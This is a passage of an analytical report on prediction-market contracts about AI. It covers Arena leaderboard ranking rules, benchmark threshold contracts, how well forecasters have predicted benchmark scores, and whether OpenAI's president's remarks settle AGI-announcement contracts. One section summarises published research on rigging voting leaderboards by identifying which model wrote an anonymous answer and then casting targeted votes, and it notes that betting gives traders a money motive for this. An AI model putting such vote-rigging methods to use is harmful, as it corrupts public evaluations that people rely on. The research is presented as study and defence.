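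The newer and older rules can order the places below first differently. Suppose model A scores 1505 with a margin of 4 points, B scores 1496 with a margin of 3, and C scores 1494 with a margin of 10. B's range ends at 1499 and A's starts at 1501, so B ranks second. C's range extends to 1504, overlapping A's, so C shares first rank with A. C therefore finishes second overall under the newer rule, while B does under the older one.

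Using unrounded scores makes more difference for first place. Under the October 2025 rules, Google would have won a tie with OpenAI on displayed scores because ties were broken alphabetically. Under the rules for the end of 2026, a lead of a tenth of a point is enough to win.

### How small a lead can decide the payout

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each vote as a match between two players of unknown strength. On the Elo scale familiar from chess, the formula is:

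Chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) ÷ 400))

With a lead of 10 points, the power of 10 is 10^(−0.025), or 0.944, and the chance is 1 ÷ 1.944, which is 51.4%.

| Lead in points | Share of votes the leader wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |

In 1,000 direct comparisons, a model with a 10-point lead wins about 514 and loses 486. Few users would notice that difference, but it decides whether a Yes share pays $1 or nothing. Chance alone can also produce a lead this small. If two equally good models met only each other, it would take about 4,600 votes before a 51.4% result fell outside the usual 95% margin of error, and about 460,000 votes for a 1-point lead. These figures are only a guide, because Arena's scores also depend on each model's matches against others, but a narrow lead at noon on the check date may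 reflect which visitors happened to vote that week.

### Splitting the price into release and quality

A company can lead at the end of the year with a new model or with one it already has. The price of its contract therefore combines several chances:

Chance of leading = (chance that the new model arrives in time × chance that it leads) + (chance that it does not arrive × chance that an older model leads)

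"In time" means on the leaderboard by the check time, which can be later than the public release. Suppose traders think a company's new model has a 70% chance of arriving and would then lead with a chance of 60%, while the older model would lead with a chance of 10%:

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 45%

A company's ranking contract might have a 60% chance of paying out if its new model is released and a 10% chance if it isn't. If news of a safety review cuts the chance of release to 40%, the contract's price should fall to 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 30%, even though nobody has changed their opinion of the model. A reader who saw only the ranking contract might conclude that the company had fallen behind.

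On 14 August, traders expected OpenAI to release Astra but doubted that it would rank first on Arena. Kalshi's traders gave OpenAI a 14.5% chance of having the best AI at the end of 2026, while Polymarket's gave Astra an 89% chance of release by 31 October. Even if all of OpenAI's chance came from Astra being released by then, a released Astra would have at most about a 16% chance (14.5 ÷ 89) of leading at the end of the year. That figure is approximate because the two venues have different traders and fees, but no plausible error would make Astra the favourite.

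### Can someone move the ranking?

Companies can improve their ranking by choosing what to submit. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Arena had let a few companies test many private versions of their models and publish only the results they wanted. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's comparisons, which could help a company train models to suit Arena's voters.

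Private testing can inflate a company's best score through luck alone. If a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, the top scorer will appear, on average, about 10 points better than it is.

Arena's operators replied in 2025 that the paper contained factual errors and a flawed simulation, that they publish scores only for the model a company releases, and that the ranking is based on fresh votes from real people. Fresh votes weaken the objection about luck, since a lucky score drifts towards the true one as votes accumulate. A contract that settles in a model's first days is therefore more exposed to luck than one that settles months later. Even with fresh votes, a company benefits from choosing the version that Arena's visitors like best.

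Outsiders can also try to change the ranking by voting. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could identify which model had written an anonymous answer more than 95% of the time and then always vote for a favourite. In an offline simulation of Arena, roughly a thousand votes were enough to alter the ranking. The method in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang, Du and colleagues, 2025) needed only hundreds of votes. It uses the fact that all the scores are linked, so a vote between two other models can also help the favourite.

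Neither study shows that anyone has done this to win a bet, and Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on defences. But betting gives people outside the AI companies a financial reason to try. A trader with 20,000 Yes shares bought at 45 cents gains $11,000 if the company leads and loses $9,000 if it does not. If a thousand votes would change the result, that $20,000 difference makes each vote worth $20 to the trader. The attack works best when the leaders are a few points apart. The contract is also near 50 cents then, and a successful attacker has much to gain.

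### What a threshold contract measures

A threshold contract pays if a measured value reaches a set level, so it doesn't require a model to beat its rivals. Some of these contracts use a model's first Arena score. In mid-August, Orrery's *Will OpenAI’s Astra model debut on the Arena Leaderboard* (2026) showed a 44% chance that Astra would start at 1500 or higher. Companion pages showed 70% for 1490 and 19% for 1510. Taken together, the three prices describe a forecast:

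| Outcome | Implied chance |
|---|---|
| Below 1490, or no qualifying score | 30% |
| 1490 to 1499 | 26% |
| 1500 to 1509 | 25% |
| 1510 or higher | 19% |

The price falls from 70% to 19% over 20 score points, a lead that would give one model 52.9% of the votes against another. These prices are less precise than they look because traders had staked very little. The 1500 contract had traded $366 in total, and the price of the 1490 contract had jumped 14.5 percentage points within an hour.

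The debut contract uses the score displayed at noon Eastern time on the day after the model first appears. Unlike the year-end ranking contract, it ignores unrounded values, so if Arena rounds to the nearest point, a true score of 1499.6 would count as 1500. Scores labelled "AutoEval" do not count. If no qualifying model appears by 31 December, the contract settles as No, so a delayed release lowers the price, as a weak model would.

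A score from the first day or two is based on few votes. If Astra's long-run score were 1495 and its first-day score had a standard error of 6 points, its displayed score that day would have a 23% chance of being 1500 or more. The contract could pay out even if the score fell below 1500 within a week.

Struct's April listing includes contracts on academic tests. Traders gave a 37% chance that an OpenAI GPT model would score at least 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, and a 9% chance that one would reach 70% on "the FrontierMath Exam". FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, grouped into tiers by difficulty. The contract's title doesn't specify a tier, and its listed end date of 28 February had already passed. Without the full rules, a reader cannot tell which tiers counted or what the deadline was.

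### Why the same score can settle two ways

The result of a test depends on the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and retries. A clear case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which a model has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model on the same hidden puzzles:

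| Harness | What the model keeps between steps | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long sessions compressed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

A contract on "an OpenAI model scoring at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3" would pay out under the Provider Adapter harness but not the Standard one. Astra used a higher effort setting in the Standard run, so extra effort does not explain its better result with the Provider Adapter.

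There is a fair case for either figure. The Standard harness is better for comparisons because it treats every company's model alike. The Provider Adapter is closer to what customers get: OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a feature of Codex, the company's coding tool, that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. Contracts that rely on "credible reporting" would probably settle on the more widely quoted figure. Willison mentions the 99.9% in his short post on the launch, as does Polymarket in the commentary on its follow-up contract.

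Changes to the test itself can have the same effect. In June, Epoch AI (2026) published a new version of FrontierMath, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after correcting errors in 42% of all problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at its launch in 2025. A model that solved 33 problems in each version would score 66% on the old set and 77% on the new one. It would miss a 70% threshold in May and pass it in July with no gain in ability.

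Composite scores can fall for the same reason. When Astra launched, Willison quoted its score as 61 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis then moved to version 4.3 of the index, and by 9 September both models scored 53 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A contract on reaching 60 would have paid out on the launch figures but not a week later.

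Companies also revise their own results. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI had changed several scores in its launch announcement after publishing it. Some of Astra's scores improved, while some of the scores listed for Anthropic's models got worse. If a contract settles on a company's announcement, a trader needs to know which version of the announcement counts.

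A benchmark can also stop being a reliable measure of skill before the contract expires. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 real software problems. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, covers an audit OpenAI published in February 2026 of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions, so a model that wrote good code for every problem could score as low as 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a contract on reaching 90% could pay out because a model remembered the expected answers rather than because it was better at coding. If companies stopped reporting the score, there might be nothing to settle the contract on.

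### The wording a sound threshold contract needs

A contract on ARC-AGI-3 could avoid most of these problems with a rule such as this: "Pays $1 if ARC Prize's leaderboard shows a score of at least 90.0% for an OpenAI model on the ARC-AGI-3 Semi-Private set, run by ARC Prize on its Standard harness, at noon Eastern time on 31 December 2026." The full rules would also need to fix the following points:

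- Version: the contract uses the puzzles in force when trading opens. If ARC Prize later changes them, only scores on the original set count.
- Model: the rules state whether an unreleased model qualifies and how to identify OpenAI's models if the company changes their names.
- Test conditions: any effort setting is allowed, but the rules set a maximum cost and number of attempts.
- Rounding: the displayed score decides, so 89.9% fails even if a news report rounds it to 90%.
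- Corrections: changes that ARC Prize publishes within seven days of the check time count, and later ones do not.
- Missing result: if ARC Prize withdraws the benchmark, the contract settles at its last traded price. If the benchmark continues but OpenAI's model has no score, it settles as No.

The last rule can settle a missing result as No or at the last price. Settling as No is simpler, but it lowers the price to reflect the chance that the benchmark disappears, which has nothing to do with the model. Settling at the last price avoids this but gives traders a reason to manipulate the price if they expect a withdrawal.

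A contract can be precisely worded and still not measure what a reader wants to know. The rule above would have excluded Astra's 99.9% in September. An exchange could list a second contract that is identical except that it names the Provider Adapter harness. The difference between the two prices would then show how much of the expected score traders attribute to the software around the model.

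## How well have traders and forecasters predicted benchmark results?

People have published forecasts of AI benchmark scores since at least 2021, and some can now be compared with the results. The early forecasts were far too low. For 2025, one large survey was close to the actual results, but several other forecasts were much too high. Forecasts for 2026 have so far been too low again. Most of this evidence comes from paid contests, surveys and play-money markets, since few people have traded benchmark contracts for real money.

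### The first paid forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks over the next four years. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested computer vision. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

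| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecast for the top MATH score was 12.7%, about 38 points below the actual 50.3%. A model called Minerva set that record, and its results came out on 30 June, the day the forecasts fell due. The record had been about 7% until then, so the forecast would have been too high if it had fallen due a day earlier.

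Bad luck with the date doesn't explain the whole miss. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The group gave about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%, even with four more years to reach it. Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, which may have hurt them on MMLU, but Eli Lifland, who took part, was 90% sure that even without the limit, the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile.

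Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the following year. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median, while the MMLU score was above his median but well within his range. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he judged that Metaculus had done about as well as he had. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again, despite having an extra month of information. People who had just seen a large surprise could evidently make good forecasts a year ahead, but there were only two questions, and Steinhardt was assessing his own forecasts.

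### The 2022 tournament and the Olympiad gold medal

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and others "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. They competed in teams for money prizes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The organiser published the first results in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, including the probabilities each group had given to what later happened in AI:

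| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The best score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters and experts had both thought this very unlikely, giving it probabilities of 2.3% and 8.6% respectively. Their Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

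After the jump in MATH scores in 2022, a reader commenting on Steinhardt's post was surprised that Metaculus's forecast date for an Olympiad gold medal had hardly moved. The jump also surprised the tournament's superforecasters. At first they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, and Minerva reached 50.3% close to the deadline for those first forecasts. Steinhardt attributes the low figure to their failure to predict Minerva. He acknowledges that they may have run out of time, but still sees it as a sign of miscalibrated intuitions. He also says the experts may have done better simply because they knew of the result in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

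The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they actually did. So the low AI forecasts don't come from general caution about new technology.

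The experts had an advantage on AI, but across all 38 questions with known answers, they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that continued the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which suit such a formula. The formula would have been much less useful for MATH in 2021, when there were only a few low scores to extrapolate from.

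### Surveys and expert panels since 2025

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its questions about 2026 include LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, and the 80% time horizon. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, calculates this as the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, above which a model's success rate drops below 80%.

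| Measure and deadline | Forecasters | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 matches human experts), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
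| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | Panel's experts | About 7% | 14% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Panel's experts | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 h 06 min by 8 May |

The first three starting scores include OpenAI's o3 results, which came out around the time the survey opened. The organisers added these results several weeks later, so some people had already answered using lower figures.

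The survey's median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Its median for Cybench was 20 points too low, and some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks. Its median for SWE-bench Verified, 88%, was 7 points too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had lowered scores, but the faulty tests that OpenAI's audit later found may have made 88% almost impossible for a model that had not memorised some of the expected answers.

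These respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A more typical group might have forecast scores that were too low. Within the survey, however, people who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. Even this group badly underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

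The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in November and December 2025 for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, matching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

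That set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the institute's post. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them. The experts' forecast amounted to about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a score of 33% is consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere between about 15% and 58%. The forecast was still too low, because the question was about the highest score, but the gap is weaker evidence of the model's ability than the percentages suggest.

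The time horizon forecasts may prove more accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That was already above the public's median, and the rise from 1.5 hours was 84% of the increase experts had expected by December.

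The experts' figure implies that the time horizon would double about every seven months, roughly its average pace from 2019 to 2025. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted faster growth. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest task models could complete half the time would grow from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March she considered this clearly too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

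Another of the panel's forecasts may come true early. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026, which is still short of beating them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, disputes the claim of parity for questions taken from prediction markets. By 11 August, neither the superforecasters' median nor any AI system had reliably beaten the market prices that forecasters receive with those questions.

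### What the markets expected of FrontierMath

FrontierMath has attracted more market forecasts than most benchmarks. The 2025 figures come from Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) and from the related questions listed on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The 2026 figures come from Manifold's *Will an AI achieve 80% performance* and *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*. Neither site uses real money for betting.

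| Question | Venue | Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in 2025 | Metaculus | February 2025 | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| Best score in 2025 | Manifold | 30 October 2025 | 46.4% | 40.7% |
| Best score in 2025 | Manifold | December 2025 | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| Above 40% before 2026 | Manifold | 30 October 2025 | 34% chance | 40.7% |
| Best score on Tier 4, the hardest problems, in 2025 | Manifold | 30 October 2025 | 50% chance of 10–20% | 18.8% on 21 December |
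| At least 80% on the easier tiers before 2027 | Manifold | March 2026 | 39% chance | 87% in June 2026 |
| At least 80% on Tier 4 by the end of 2026 | Manifold | 9 May 2026 | 16% chance | 88% in June 2026 |

The forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high. The median of 15 Metaculus forecasters was 25 points above the result, while the AI Digest survey's median for the same score was less than a point off. Manifold's estimate rose from 46.4% to 57.2% as the deadline approached, but the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. In October, Manifold traders put the chance of any score above 40% at 34%, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 46.4%. The two questions may have been about different scores, or too few people may have been trading to make the prices consistent.

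Forecasters made the opposite mistake in 2026. In March, a trader on Manifold bet against a score of 80% on the easier tiers, arguing that current types of AI system would level off at around 70%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) reported that Anthropic's new model scored 87% on those tiers and 88% on Tier 4. In September, OpenAI announced a score of 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra. In both February and May, Manifold's traders had given a score of 90% or more only a 4% chance.

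These results overstate the traders' mistake because they come from FrontierMath after Epoch AI corrected it in June. A trader commenting on the Manifold page before the correction put the best Tier 4 score at 42%. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected problems, well behind Claude Fable 5. Better models and corrected problems both contributed to the rise, but the published scores don't show how much each contributed. Metaculus annulled its question on the best Tier 4 score before September 2026, so that forecast will never count as right or wrong.

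Polymarket's real-money contract on an AI model scoring at least 90% on FrontierMath in 2025 also failed to come true, as the best score was less than half that. People traded $155,000 on it, according to Accrue's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*. The outcome is not necessarily a forecasting error, since a contract that trades at 3 cents should usually pay nothing. Polymarket's follow-up contract for 2026 had attracted only 189 traders by 12 June, according to Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027*.

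Traders have been too optimistic about individual companies as well. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the price of its Polymarket contract on having the best AI model fell, so traders had evidently expected more. The contract compared OpenAI with its rivals, so its price could fall even if a new model improved on all of OpenAI's earlier ones, if traders had expected it to beat Google's by more.

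### Do forecasters underestimate progress as a rule?

Most of the misses in the contests and panels are on the low side, but they are not independent. MATH and MMLU were in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, so the same advances surprised both groups. The superforecasters' four probabilities in the tournament show how much this matters. If the four outcomes had nothing to do with each other, the chance of all four would be

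0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000, which would make the forecasts look absurd. But better language models helped with all four. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal the smallest of the probabilities, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The truth lies somewhere between, and the forecasts still look poor, but four surprises with a common cause are closer to one surprise than to four.

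Grouped this way, the record contains perhaps four separate episodes. Forecasts were too low in Steinhardt's first contest and the 2022 tournament, mixed for 2025, and too low so far for 2026. If forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction, forecasts would still be too low in at least three of four episodes 31% of the time.

Low forecasts also look worse than high ones because the best score on an unchanged test can't go down. When the MATH record was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could turn out at most 5.8 points too high, but up to 87.3 points too low. A fairer check is how often results exceed the median forecast, which should be about half the time. In the AI Digest survey, four of the five results exceeded the median, two of them only barely.

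Unfinished questions add to the imbalance. If a model passes an end-of-2026 forecast in May, the forecast is already known to be too low, but no forecast can be shown to be too high until the year ends. A count made partway through the year will therefore overstate the share of underestimates.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how accurate forecasts are. Researchers tend to design new tests that current models fail, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Forecasters who treat a low starting score as a sign of slow progress will often be wrong on such tests. Abilities that improve slowly get less attention. One example is resistance to altered images, the only area in Steinhardt's first contest where progress fell short of the forecast.

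Even with these caveats, forecasters have given too little probability to large jumps on tests where AI still scored poorly, and superforecasters did this more than AI experts. When a benchmark is new and the best score is low, it makes more sense to keep the median and allow a much larger chance of a very high score than to add a fixed number of points to every forecast. A fixed increase would have made the 2025 survey worse on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, and the Metaculus forecast worse still. It is unclear whether traders on Kalshi or Polymarket make the same mistake, because so few of their benchmark contracts have attracted much money.

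## What has to happen for an AGI contract to pay out?

AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket pay out when a company announces that it has built AGI, even if nobody shows what the system can do. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president came close to making such an announcement. Whether his words were enough depends on small differences between the contracts' rules.

### The wording of the three contracts

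Polymarket's contract covers only OpenAI and runs to 31 December 2026. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), a page from a service that tracks both exchanges, reproduces its rules. Kalshi has one date ladder for OpenAI and another for any company. Their rules appear in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*

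| | Polymarket, OpenAI | Kalshi, OpenAI | Kalshi, any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to speak | OpenAI or "an official representative" | OpenAI | The company claiming AGI |
| What they have to announce | That OpenAI "has created" AGI | That OpenAI has "attained AGI" | Explicitly, that the company has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI |
| Resolution source | OpenAI, plus "a consensus of credible reporting" | OpenAI | The company, 19 news outlets and US securities filings |
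| Price | Before 2027: 12% | Before 2027: 15%; 2028: 26%; 2030: 44% | Before 2029: 64%; 2030: 71%; 2031: 73% |
| Date of price | 3 June 2026 | 3 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 |

None of the three defines AGI. Polymarket's rules make OpenAI's statements the primary source but also use press reports, and have no provision for conflicts between the two. That is one reason ClearMarket's scoring formula gives the wording only a C for clarity.

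Kalshi's contract on whether any company will announce AGI has the most careful rules. Describing a system as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" does not qualify. The definition of a company is much looser. A private firm counts if people can verify that it exists and at least two of the listed outlets have covered its financing or business. If two of those outlets had covered a start-up's latest funding round and it then announced AGI on its website, Yes holders would have a good claim to be paid.

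This helps explain why traders put the chance of any company announcing AGI before 2030 at 71% but gave OpenAI only 44% two months earlier. The 27-point gap is only roughly the chance that another company makes the claim and OpenAI does not, because a vague statement from OpenAI could satisfy the OpenAI contract but fail the stricter rules of the any-company contract.

### Why an announcement can differ from a capability

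A company might announce AGI because it has built it, or announce it without having done so. The price covers both:

Chance of an announcement = (chance of AGI × chance that the company then announces it) + (chance of no AGI × chance that it announces AGI anyway)

Suppose a trader thinks OpenAI has a 10% chance of building AGI by the deadline. The trader expects OpenAI to announce it 60% of the time if it does, and 8% of the time if it doesn't:

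0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 13%

Another trader gives AGI a 2% chance but puts the chance of an empty claim at 12%. The chance of a payout also comes to 13% (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.12). The two traders would pay the same price, although the first thinks AGI is five times as likely as the second does.

Executives have already claimed AGI without applying a consistent test. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts three such declarations by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. In March Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he did not mention that definition when he declared on 6 September that OpenAI's Astra had reached AGI.

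A company could also build AGI without calling it that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine news site, reported that days before Astra's launch he called it "a very poorly defined term" at best and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term. If OpenAI released a system that did most jobs better than people but called it something else, all the contracts that depend on OpenAI announcing AGI would pay nothing.

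### What Brockman said

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that "we're into the AGI era now" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before Astra was announced. He was less sure which model would cross most people's threshold for AGI, but he expected it to happen "somewhere in there", with the previous model, Astra or the next one.

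At the press briefing on 3 September, he predicted that people would look back on this period as when AGI was created, and said "it might be about this model". He also told reporters it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

Reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account in The New Stack, a technology publication, quoted by the blogger M.G. Siegler. He was also asked whether he himself thought OpenAI had reached AGI, the Israeli news site ynet reports in *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*. Tech Trenches gives his reply in English as "For me personally, I do think we're there." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), *"Welcome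 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

### Whether his words were enough

Holders of Yes shares on Polymarket have a reasonable case. Brockman is OpenAI's president and was speaking at its own launch event, so he was plainly an official representative. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he replied that "we're there", and "we" can only mean the company. The rules don't require a written statement, a formal declaration or evidence. Some of the press also reported his words as a claim that AGI existed. The Next Web's headline was *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), and Fried's headline attributes the "AGI era" to OpenAI itself.

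The case for No is that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "for me personally", which marked the view as his own rather than the company's. When asked whether OpenAI was declaring AGI, he did not take the opportunity to announce it. Android Authority concluded that he "stopped short" of declaring it on OpenAI's behalf. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company made no formal claim in its launch materials. Because news outlets are divided, it is hard to find the "consensus of credible reporting" that the rules mention.

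No is the better reading, because the contract depends on an announcement by OpenAI, and Brockman avoided speaking for OpenAI on that point. A dispute could still be close, because UMA's voters might follow the headlines if they expected most other voters to do so.

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI is less favourable to Yes. The outcome has to be "verified from OpenAI", so press reports of an AGI claim don't count unless OpenAI confirms it. A Yes holder could argue that a company president speaking at an OpenAI briefing speaks for OpenAI. To accept that, Kalshi's staff would have to treat a personal opinion as a corporate announcement, even though OpenAI's launch materials didn't claim AGI.

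Under Kalshi's rules for any company, the answer is clearly No, because the announcement must state explicitly that the company has AGI. "We're there" doesn't include the word AGI, which appears only in the reporter's question, and "the AGI era" describes a period of history. Huang's post saying "AGI has arrived" doesn't qualify either, because The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he credited OpenAI's model. Nvidia has therefore not announced that it achieved AGI, and a statement from OpenAI's supplier doesn't count as an announcement by OpenAI.

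A slightly different rule would have given the opposite result. The Manifold question *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* counted a claim by "a top OpenAI executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman". Brockman's answer would very probably have met that rule, but it came eight months after the deadline. Another Manifold question, *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, accepted "statements from key executives" as official communications.

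### What happened to the contracts afterwards

Polymarket's contract seems to have remained open for at least a few days, since Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (2026) promised readers on 7 September the odds that "crypto bettors" were giving on what OpenAI would announce before 2027. It is unclear how far the price moved after the briefing, whether anyone proposed settling the contract as Yes, and whether Kalshi reviewed its own contracts. The prices of 12% and 15% for an announcement before 2027 date from months before the launch, so they don't show how traders interpreted Brockman's words.

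A later price would also need careful reading. A trader holding Yes could now win in two ways, through a clear announcement by the deadline or through a generous interpretation of what Brockman had already said. If the chance of a clear announcement is 10%, and the chance that voters would otherwise accept his words is 15%, the contract is worth

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 23.5 cents

A rise from 12% to 23% could therefore come entirely from uncertainty about the rules, with nobody thinking better of Astra.

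The same uncertainty makes it risky to bet on price differences between the exchanges. Suppose Yes costs 12 cents on Polymarket and No costs 85 cents on Kalshi, both for an OpenAI announcement before 2027. Buying one of each costs 97 cents and pays $1 if UMA's voters and Kalshi's staff reach the same decision, but $2 or nothing if they disagree. The trader loses the full 97 cents if OpenAI makes a statement that satisfies Kalshi's staff but not UMA's voters. A small gap between the two prices may therefore persist even if neither group of traders is wrong about OpenAI.

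### What OpenAI gains or loses by announcing AGI

For years OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest early backer, made AGI a legal matter. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the terms changed:

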